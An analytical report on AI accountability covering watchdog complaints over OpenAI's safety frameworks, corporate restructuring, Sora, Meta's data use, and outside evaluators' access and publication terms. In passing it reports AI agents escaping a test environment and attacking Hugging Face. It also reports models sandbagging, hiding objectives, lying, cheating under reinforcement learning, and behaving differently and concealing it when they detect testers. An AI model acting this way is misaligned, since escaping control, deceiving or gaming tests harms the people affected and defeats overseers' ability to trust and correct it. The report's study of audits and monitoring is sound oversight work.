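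The argument depends on a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each level of danger, the table has columns for what the model can do, the harm that might follow, and safeguards. For a model rated high in cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for strong safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The harm column, however, has one paragraph about criminals automating cyberattacks and a second about a model that can get past OpenAI's own controls. The second paragraph begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

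OpenAI read that phrase as a condition on the safeguards. It called the wording ambiguous, but told Fortune that it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

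Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because it had no definitive test for it and one of its earlier, weaker models had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Calvin was not neutral, since Encode had sponsored the law. Zach Stein-Perlman had less at stake when he reviewed the framework in April 2025, ten months before the dispute. He noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered this kind of safeguard.

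The critics have the better reading of the table. The condition appears in the description of a harm, not in the list of safeguards, where a reader would look for exceptions. A separate table in the framework also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is rated high in any tracked category, although OpenAI labels this only a "potential response". OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, though. Safeguards against misalignment mainly address the second harm, which depends on autonomy, so the drafters may well have meant to require them only for models with that autonomy.

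The critics' case has a weakness, because the framework ties these safeguards to large-scale use inside OpenAI, not to a public release. OpenAI said at launch that its engineers had used early versions of the model to debug its own training, but that alone does not show that internal use was large-scale. A court would need OpenAI's internal records to settle the point, and The Midas Project could not get them.

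Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could demand those records and bring a case. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Bonta has not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. He may have found the complaint weak or too small to justify the effort, or he may never have looked at it. The Midas Project cannot tell which from the lack of an announcement.

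### What happened after the complaint

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under the California law. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. In the new document, the middle of three risk tiers for cyberattacks closely follows the old definition of "high". But in the section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that depend on the model's capability and how the company releases it, without tying a particular safeguard to that tier. The sentence that caused the dispute is therefore missing from what OpenAI now identifies as its legal framework, and a similar complaint would be harder to make.

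The new framework also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety rules under the EU's Code of Practice, which the company would have needed anyway. It adds coverage of loss of control, meaning people's inability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. For these reasons, we can't conclude that OpenAI wrote the framework to escape complaints.

The Midas Project soon used the new document against OpenAI. In September it alleged that OpenAI had committed at least three further breaches by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the safety documents for these models do not mention the tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and pointed to its evaluations under the older framework, which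 rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. The Midas Project answered that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

An outsider can check this second complaint more easily than the first, because they can see that the tiers are missing without interpreting a table. OpenAI still has some grounds to dispute it. It promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It could also have assigned tiers privately, and then the complaint would depend on whether it had promised to publish them.

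By then a much larger incident had drawn Attorney General Bonta's attention. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November.

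The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had cooperated with the attorney general and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

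The state's claim that OpenAI ignored its own safety policies resembles The Midas Project's, but the investigation grew out of the attack, which OpenAI itself disclosed, rather than the watchdog's complaints. The suit's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says Politico reported that the attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, which may be why the caption omits that law.

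OpenAI's conduct changed after the attack. OpenAI says that for Astra it introduced monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and a mandatory alignment test before broader internal use. These measures are close to what The Midas Project had said was missing in February. But The Next Web reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because its agents had broken out. That is a far more likely cause of the changes than The Midas Project's complaint, which OpenAI had been disputing for months.

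### OpenAI's change of corporate form

Campaigners had more success with OpenAI's corporate structure, because two officials could block the company's plan. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into an ordinary for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares in the new company but lost control of it.

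State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity's assets no longer serve the purpose they were given for. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so its critics took their case to the attorneys general of both states. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had been writing to California's attorney general since early 2024. Dozens of California nonprofits petitioned for an inquiry, and former OpenAI employees and legal scholars published an open letter against the plan. In 2025 The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of evidence about the company's governance and its leaders' conflicts of interest.

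OpenAI gave up the central part of the plan in May 2025 and said that the nonprofit would keep control, crediting discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The attorneys general accepted a revised plan that October. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that an 18-month investigation had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California. The agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

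The review also let officials raise other concerns. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board in September 2025, while they were still considering the plan, about how its products treat users, especially children. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT later that month, but it was also under pressure from a lawsuit that Adam Raine's family had filed in August.

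Others also opposed the restructuring, including Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor and was suing to stop it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's lawyers suspected that some of its critics were working with competitors, and subpoenaed Encode to find out. The campaigners probably affected the outcome, since they gave the attorneys general legal arguments and evidence of public concern. But they could not have stopped the plan alone, and some had wanted more, such as moving the charity's assets to a fully independent foundation.

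Critics also filed a tax complaint about OpenAI's nonprofit with the Internal Revenue Service, which can penalise a charity or withdraw its tax exemption if insiders profit from it improperly. Federal law keeps tax examinations confidential, so a complainant normally learns only that the agency received the complaint. No public result has followed, and as with the attorney general's silence over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders can't tell whether officials rejected the complaint, ignored it or are still working on it.

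It's also unclear how much the safety concessions achieved. About a year after accepting them, Bonta sued the company and its controlling nonprofit for testing dangerous models without proper oversight. If he is right, the required safety committee did not prevent the kind of failure it was supposed to catch.

### Sora and Meta's training data

Campaigns on consumer harm and privacy also had mixed results. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, an app that makes realistic videos from written descriptions. People used it to put public figures, living and dead, into invented scenes. On 11 November Public Citizen sent a letter to OpenAI, and to Congress, demanding that the company withdraw the app. It argued that OpenAI had rushed the app out ahead of competitors with too few protections against deepfakes and harassment.

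Ortutay and O'Brien describe how OpenAI had already changed Sora for other people. In October it reached an agreement with Martin Luther King Jr.'s family to prevent disrespectful depictions of him, and another with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies. It also added limits on well-known characters after complaints from rights holders, including a Japanese trade association. J.B. Branch, who wrote Public Citizen's letter, said this was "all well and good if you're famous". Film studios and estates can sue over a likeness or a copyright, and OpenAI wanted to do business with some of them. An ordinary woman who finds a degrading video of herself has much less leverage, and so does a nonprofit that speaks for her.

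In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app. Public Citizen got what it had asked for within five months, but press reports attributed the decision to the cost of computing power and OpenAI's wish to focus on more profitable products. A list of campaign victories that included Sora could be accurate and still mislead readers about why the app closed.

Nonprofits have a stronger position under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, because a complainant can take an authority to court if it does not respond within three months. The Austrian group noyb, which the lawyer Max Schrems founded, specialises in such cases. On 6 June 2024 it filed complaints in 11 European countries against Meta, which planned to train AI models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered users a way to object, but noyb argued that the law required Meta to ask for their consent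 first.

Eight days later Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU. noyb credited its complaints for the pause. The Irish regulator said the pause followed its intensive talks with Meta, which had begun before noyb filed anything. The complaints and the talks probably both contributed, since complaints in 11 countries made it harder for the regulator to settle the matter quietly.

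The pause lasted almost a year. Meta began training on the posts in May 2025, after giving users clearer notices and a simpler form for objecting, but it still didn't ask for consent. noyb threatened further legal action, and a German consumer organisation sought an emergency injunction, which a court in Cologne refused. noyb lost on its main demand, but the campaign delayed Meta and made it easier to opt out, which is more than most complaints about AI companies have achieved.

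### A request for the government's own rules

Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, sought information from the government instead of a company. In 2026 the Trump administration was using an unpublished framework to test advanced AI models before release. The group requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to get it.

The White House responded quickly, releasing a first set of 132 pages by mid-September, but officials had blacked out almost everything except some names, including that of Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) quotes the group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, warning that secret terms known to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She expected to agree a schedule for further releases soon.

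The two sides did reach an agreement that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director, another part of the White House, later wrote to the group that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. So far, Protect Democracy has learned who took part in some of the discussions but very little about what they decided.

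A judge can review the government's reasons for refusing and order it to release more. The Midas Project cannot ask a court to do this when OpenAI declines to explain how it tested a model. But a court case can take years, and AI companies release new models every few months. By the time the judge decides, the government may be using different rules.

### Did the pressure change what companies do?

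The cases sort roughly as follows. "Conduct" here means what a company builds, sells or does, as opposed to what it publishes about itself.

| Case | Result | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | Conduct changed: the nonprofit kept control | Two attorneys general could block the plan; Musk's lawsuit |
| Rights holders on Sora | Conduct changed: limits on likenesses and characters | Threat of lawsuits; business deals |
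| noyb on Meta's training data | Conduct changed for almost a year, then notices and forms | The Irish regulator's own talks |
| Public Citizen on Sora | The app closed, apparently for other reasons | Computing costs; a narrower business focus |
| GPT-5.3-Codex complaint | Wording changed: a new framework three months later | EU rules required a similar document |
| Missing risk tiers | No known change | None |
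| Protect Democracy's suit | Almost nothing disclosed so far | None |

The seven cases suggest that a company is more likely to change its conduct when the person asking, or someone that person can call on, can impose serious consequences. OpenAI compromised with attorneys general and film stars, but it disputed The Midas Project's reading of its framework and kept selling the model. The cases were chosen because they drew attention, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

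It is hard to tell whether a watchdog caused a change, because companies usually face several pressures at once. During 2026 OpenAI dealt with The Midas Project's complaints, the investigation by 42 states, preparations to sell shares, lawsuits from bereaved families, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Any of these could have contributed to its decision to tighten its monitoring. The people who know the reasons also have motives to slant their accounts. A company would rather say it acted on its own initiative, while a watchdog that depends on donations would rather say it forced the change.

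Some of a watchdog's effects would also be hard to detect. Fear of a public complaint may stop a company from breaking a promise, which would leave no breach to record. The same fear may lead a company to make vaguer promises, which people would notice only if they compared the old text with the new.

Researchers studying other industries have had better data. In the 1990s activists campaigned against Nike, Reebok and Adidas over conditions in the Indonesian factories that supplied them. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), by Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse, compared wages at the kinds of plant the activists targeted with wages at other plants, before and after the campaigns. It found that real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants rose by about 50%. The campaigns and a steep rise in the legal minimum wage together produced this increase, and pressure from the US government had contributed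 to the minimum wage rise. Harrison and Scorse's later version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), still found large wage gains from the campaigns themselves and no significant loss of jobs, although smaller plants became more likely to close.

That is good evidence that activists can change conduct as well as publicity. But the conditions were favourable. Shoe buyers could easily switch brands, and the Indonesian government's factory survey recorded wages whether or not Nike wanted to disclose them. No comparable survey records how AI companies test their models.

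Research on public ratings is less encouraging. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, and their study became a standard argument for publishing grades. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the question with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), and the result did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway. They found the same drop in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

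A rise in an AI company's safety grade after a critical report could be misleading for the same reason. Ho and colleagues could catch the error because they had other counties to compare with Los Angeles, but there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and the same ratings, incidents and new laws affect nearly all of them at once.

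## What do evaluators see when a company lets them in?

With a company's permission, an evaluator can check claims that can't be checked through scorecards or complaints, but only as far as the company's terms allow. One evaluator may get a few days to test a finished model, while another may work in the company's offices and interview its staff.

### Four levels of access

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An evaluator with black-box access can send a model questions and read the answers, but can't examine anything inside it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2026 paper by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, treats access to the model, information about it, and time to test it as separate things that a company can grant or withhold.

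Suppose a company claims that its new model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon. An evaluator who can only query the finished model asks it dangerous questions, and it refuses them all. This is good evidence that the safeguards hold against those questions, but not that the model lacks the knowledge to answer them. A user who found a way around the safeguards might still get help.

Evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards to test what it can do. Developers can train a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on such a model during the assessment of GPT-5, and scored how much its guidance would help an expert compared with a novice. Outside organisations testing for biological and cyber risks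 got versions with and without safeguards, so they could separate the model's abilities from the effects of its safeguards. Several testers could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This helped them spot sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Such a test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't easily prove that the model is unable to, because the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way or run out of time.

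Access to a model's internal workings reduces that doubt. With grey-box access, evaluators see some of the numbers behind an answer, such as the probability the model gave to each word. With white-box access, they see all of them and can train the model further to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Training data also helps because it shows what the model had the chance to learn. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

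Few outsiders have the equipment to use white-box access fully. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outsiders to review this experiment rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major AI companies could run one on that scale. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to the reviewers' comments, but it decided which recommendations to adopt.

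Even complete access to a model doesn't show what the company does with it. An evaluator may want to know whether the company monitors the AI agents its own engineers use, or whether a manager overruled a warning. To check, the evaluator needs documents, interviews and records of decisions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught failures like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

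AI companies gave METR different kinds of access in 2026. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages it had cut from the public version of a risk report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, run from mid-February to mid-March, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

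By the autumn METR had a private version of Anthropic's next risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to support either judgement. Even with this much access, evaluators rely on the company to hand over the right files and on its staff to speak openly.

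| Access | Claims an evaluator can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a finished model | The safeguards hold against the questions asked | What the model could do without them |
| A model with safeguards removed | How much the model can help with a dangerous task | Abilities that the tests failed to bring out |
| Internal workings and training data | Whether the model is hiding an ability or an aim | How the company uses and monitors the model |
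| Documents, staff and decisions | Whether the company follows its own rules | Anything that the company or its staff conceal |

### Time and security

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the level of access should depend on the circumstances. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a big jump in ability would call for grey-box access and substantial information. They would reserve white-box access and comprehensive information mainly for exceptional cases, such as a release that depends on the evaluators' results.

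Evaluators also need time to design tests for a particular model and repeat the ones that give odd results. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But some assessments last more than 20 working days, which can interfere with a company's release schedule.

Companies have reasonable security concerns about granting more access. A tester can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and structure, and could misuse a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, including one failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it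 treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. They also suggest interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internal workings without letting them copy the model. Embedding evaluators in the company also helps, because they can use its equipment and the most sensitive material need not leave the building.

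### How much access is enough?

Goyal and colleagues tested whether more access always improves an audit. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's depth of access to a model, query limit, and size. They repeated this for three kinds of audit.

In the first, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. In tests on 1,650 small prediction models, access to their internal workings barely helped, reducing the average error by 0.01 to 0.03. Extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor was large enough to use them. This makes sense because this kind of discrimination shows up in a model's answers. A civil rights group could therefore do much of this work from outside if the company let it send enough queries.

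The results were different when the auditor had to catch a dishonest company, which sometimes replaced the model's real answer with one the model had given to another input. Auditors who saw only the answers did no better than chance, however many queries they made. They did better when they could see inside the model, where a company would find it harder to fake consistent evidence.

In the third audit, Goyal and colleagues tested how well auditors could separate lies from honest replies by four language models with openly available weights. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations but no view of the internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 examples and a view of one layer. With 3,000 examples and a view of one layer, they scored 0.98. Seeing more layers added almost nothing on average. If this holds for larger models, a company could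 give evaluators most of what they need for such a test without exposing the whole model.

This finding may not hold, though, because Goyal and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models and trained the auditors on an existing dataset in which models lied on instruction. The experiments are stronger evidence that the right access depends on the question than that any particular amount is enough.

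### Auditing a whole company

Most of these tests concern a single model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing the company as well. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information, so that they could verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots and encouragement of self-harm. It would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

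The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, auditors get more confidential information, take less on trust and examine risks across the company. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

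At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet audit at level 3 or 4, because the technical methods and the organisations to apply them don't exist. Every audit feasible today therefore leaves a company some room to mislead its auditors.

The levels could stop a company from presenting a brief test as a full inspection. But they describe how closely the auditors looked, not how well the company did, so a company could fail a level 2 audit. Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when these no longer hold, which may happen within days if the company changes a model. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's 48 authors. They know auditing well, but their organisations would gain from more demand for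 it.

### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei said Anthropic would grant this access whether or not others followed. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day.

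Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter. It welcomed the companies' interest and set five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company and have full control over what they write.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
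- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that survives a dispute.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees, with exceptions to protect the data of customers and other third parties.

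The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns of catastrophic risk, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to both test models and investigate real-world harm, and says embedded evaluators should not replace wider public transparency.

The companies' next steps were less demanding. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that companies should have time to fix problems before publication. The White House Accord followed a week later. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but a company could keep that pledge while granting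 much less than employee-like access.

Mowshowitz points out that when OpenAI announced its own programme in November, it cited the Accord, which the programme plausibly meets, but did not mention Altman's pledge.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's team started work at Anthropic in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its four agreements on 16 November. Anthropic gave one evaluator broad access, while OpenAI agreed to a set of narrower projects.

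| Evaluator and company | Staff or duration | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff; Amodei pledged "ongoing" access | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | "Employee-like", with internal tools, equipment and workspace |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
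| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of embedded researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models |

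EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts METR's team at Anthropic at six people, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's team at OpenAI. METR's work at Anthropic concerns reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results and sometimes teaches it to cheat.

The OpenAI projects are narrower than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive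 than the pledge.

A narrow project can still give a clear answer. Apollo will test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. If its staff find an attempt in the records, that claim is false. METR can set its own priorities within its chosen training run and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will know about some of the gaps.

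Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some.

Problems outside the four projects are likely to stay hidden. OpenAI's first assessments deal with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the projects covers how ChatGPT responds to teenagers or people in a mental health crisis, although harm to these users has led to some of the most serious lawsuits against the company. Evaluators who could look around as freely as employees might notice such a problem, but Transluce's staff would have to ask OpenAI for the records.

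The companies also control how long the evaluators stay. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce last for months or weeks, so OpenAI can end the access by not renewing them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful, but the committee is still part of OpenAI. The published terms don't cover what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early.

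Amodei's promise of ongoing access is stronger, but it is still voluntary. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges wrote in September, before METR's team arrived, but the objection still applies because the October agreement gives METR access to information but no power over Anthropic. Ending that access after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, especially because Amodei presented the access as the way to verify a slowdown. That gives METR some protection, though less than a legal right to stay would.

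### Why access is not yet evidence

Evaluators with full access could still miss a serious problem, partly because there are so few of them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. By that standard, six evaluators can't audit a frontier AI company. Chiodo also told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need people who can explain what matters.

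Embedded evaluators may not have to examine everything. GovAI recommends that they start with three areas: how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. A small team could examine one of these closely. OpenAI has already worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring, and has provisionally agreed to another such assessment, according to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes.

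Restrictive terms can limit even a focused inquiry, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. Goyal and colleagues describe how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and they had little chance of discovering a cause that nobody had thought to ask about.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The money could pay to train many more evaluators, but it will not by itself produce reliable tests.

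The methods themselves are immature. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors scored 0.99 with full access and the most data, but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds of lie. For one kind, where a model chose a different answer because of the harm it might cause, detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training examples often made performance on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned the quirks of the lies in their training data. An evaluator who relied on the 0.99 score would be far too confident that a model was honest.

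Models may also behave differently when they recognise a tester. In August 2026 Transluce reported on tests that gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal this, and that researchers in the field "don't really know how to solve it". Reading a model's chain of thought is therefore a less reliable check than it was.

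Chiodo would instead study models when they don't detect that they are being observed. Embedded evaluators can do some of this by reading records of real work inside the company, and answering Apollo's question about internal use depends on such evidence. Steinhardt has doubts about relying on random samples of these records, because they show problems that have already happened and don't help anticipate new ones. Both records and tests seem necessary, because records show how a model behaved in ordinary use and tests can put it in situations that would be too dangerous to wait for.

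There is also no agreed standard for passing an evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would let a second evaluator check the first one's results, but people would still have to decide which results are acceptable.

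For its November review, METR had much of the same evidence as Anthropic and agreed that the overall risk was low, but it thought the models might have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning. Anthropic wrote that threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it. If the threshold had been a fixed score on a fixed test, anyone with the results could have settled the question.

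## Who decides what evaluators may publish?

Evaluators generally reach their own conclusions, but the companies they evaluate usually decide how much of the evidence the public sees. An evaluator working inside a company learns things the company has good reason to protect, so they agree in advance on what the evaluator may publish. There is no agreed standard for these terms, and the company can refuse entry to an evaluator who won't accept them.

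### What each contract term does to a report

The greatest power a company can ask for is the right to approve the whole report. Suppose evaluators study three companies on these terms and find two careful and one reckless. The reckless company withholds its approval, so the public reads two favourable reports. Both may be accurate, but a reader who concluded from them that AI companies are careful would be wrong. Even if a company never withholds approval, evaluators may soften their reports because they know a harsh draft might never be published.

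With a right of redaction, the company can remove passages but can't block publication of the rest. Readers can trust what remains but don't know whether the missing passages would have changed their conclusions. Evaluators can reduce this problem if the contract lets them say that something is missing and whether it mattered. For example, when METR assessed four companies in early 2026, it stated that none had removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR's Lucas Sato went further and listed what METR had cut from its evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said the cuts had no effect on the conclusions or tone.

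A company may also ask evaluators to delay publication, for instance so it can fix a security flaw before attackers read about it. OpenAI's agreements with its embedded evaluators allow such requests. A delayed report can still be complete, but by the time it is published, the company may have released or replaced the model.

Companies can influence a report without removing anything. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft. They said that, apart from the exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. OpenAI's staff knew the systems well and may have corrected mistakes. But readers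 can't see the earlier draft, so they can't tell whether the changes made the report more accurate or just gentler.

| Term | What the company can do | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the report | Block publication | The report may be accurate, but less favourable ones may never have appeared |
| Redaction without disclosure | Remove passages silently | The remaining evidence is usable, but may be one-sided |
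| Redaction with disclosure | Remove passages, while the evaluator says so | Evidence is missing, and the evaluator can say whether the conclusions depend on it |
| Delay | Postpone publication | The findings may be complete but out of date |
| Comment | Suggest changes | The evidence is there, but the company may have influenced the emphasis |

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

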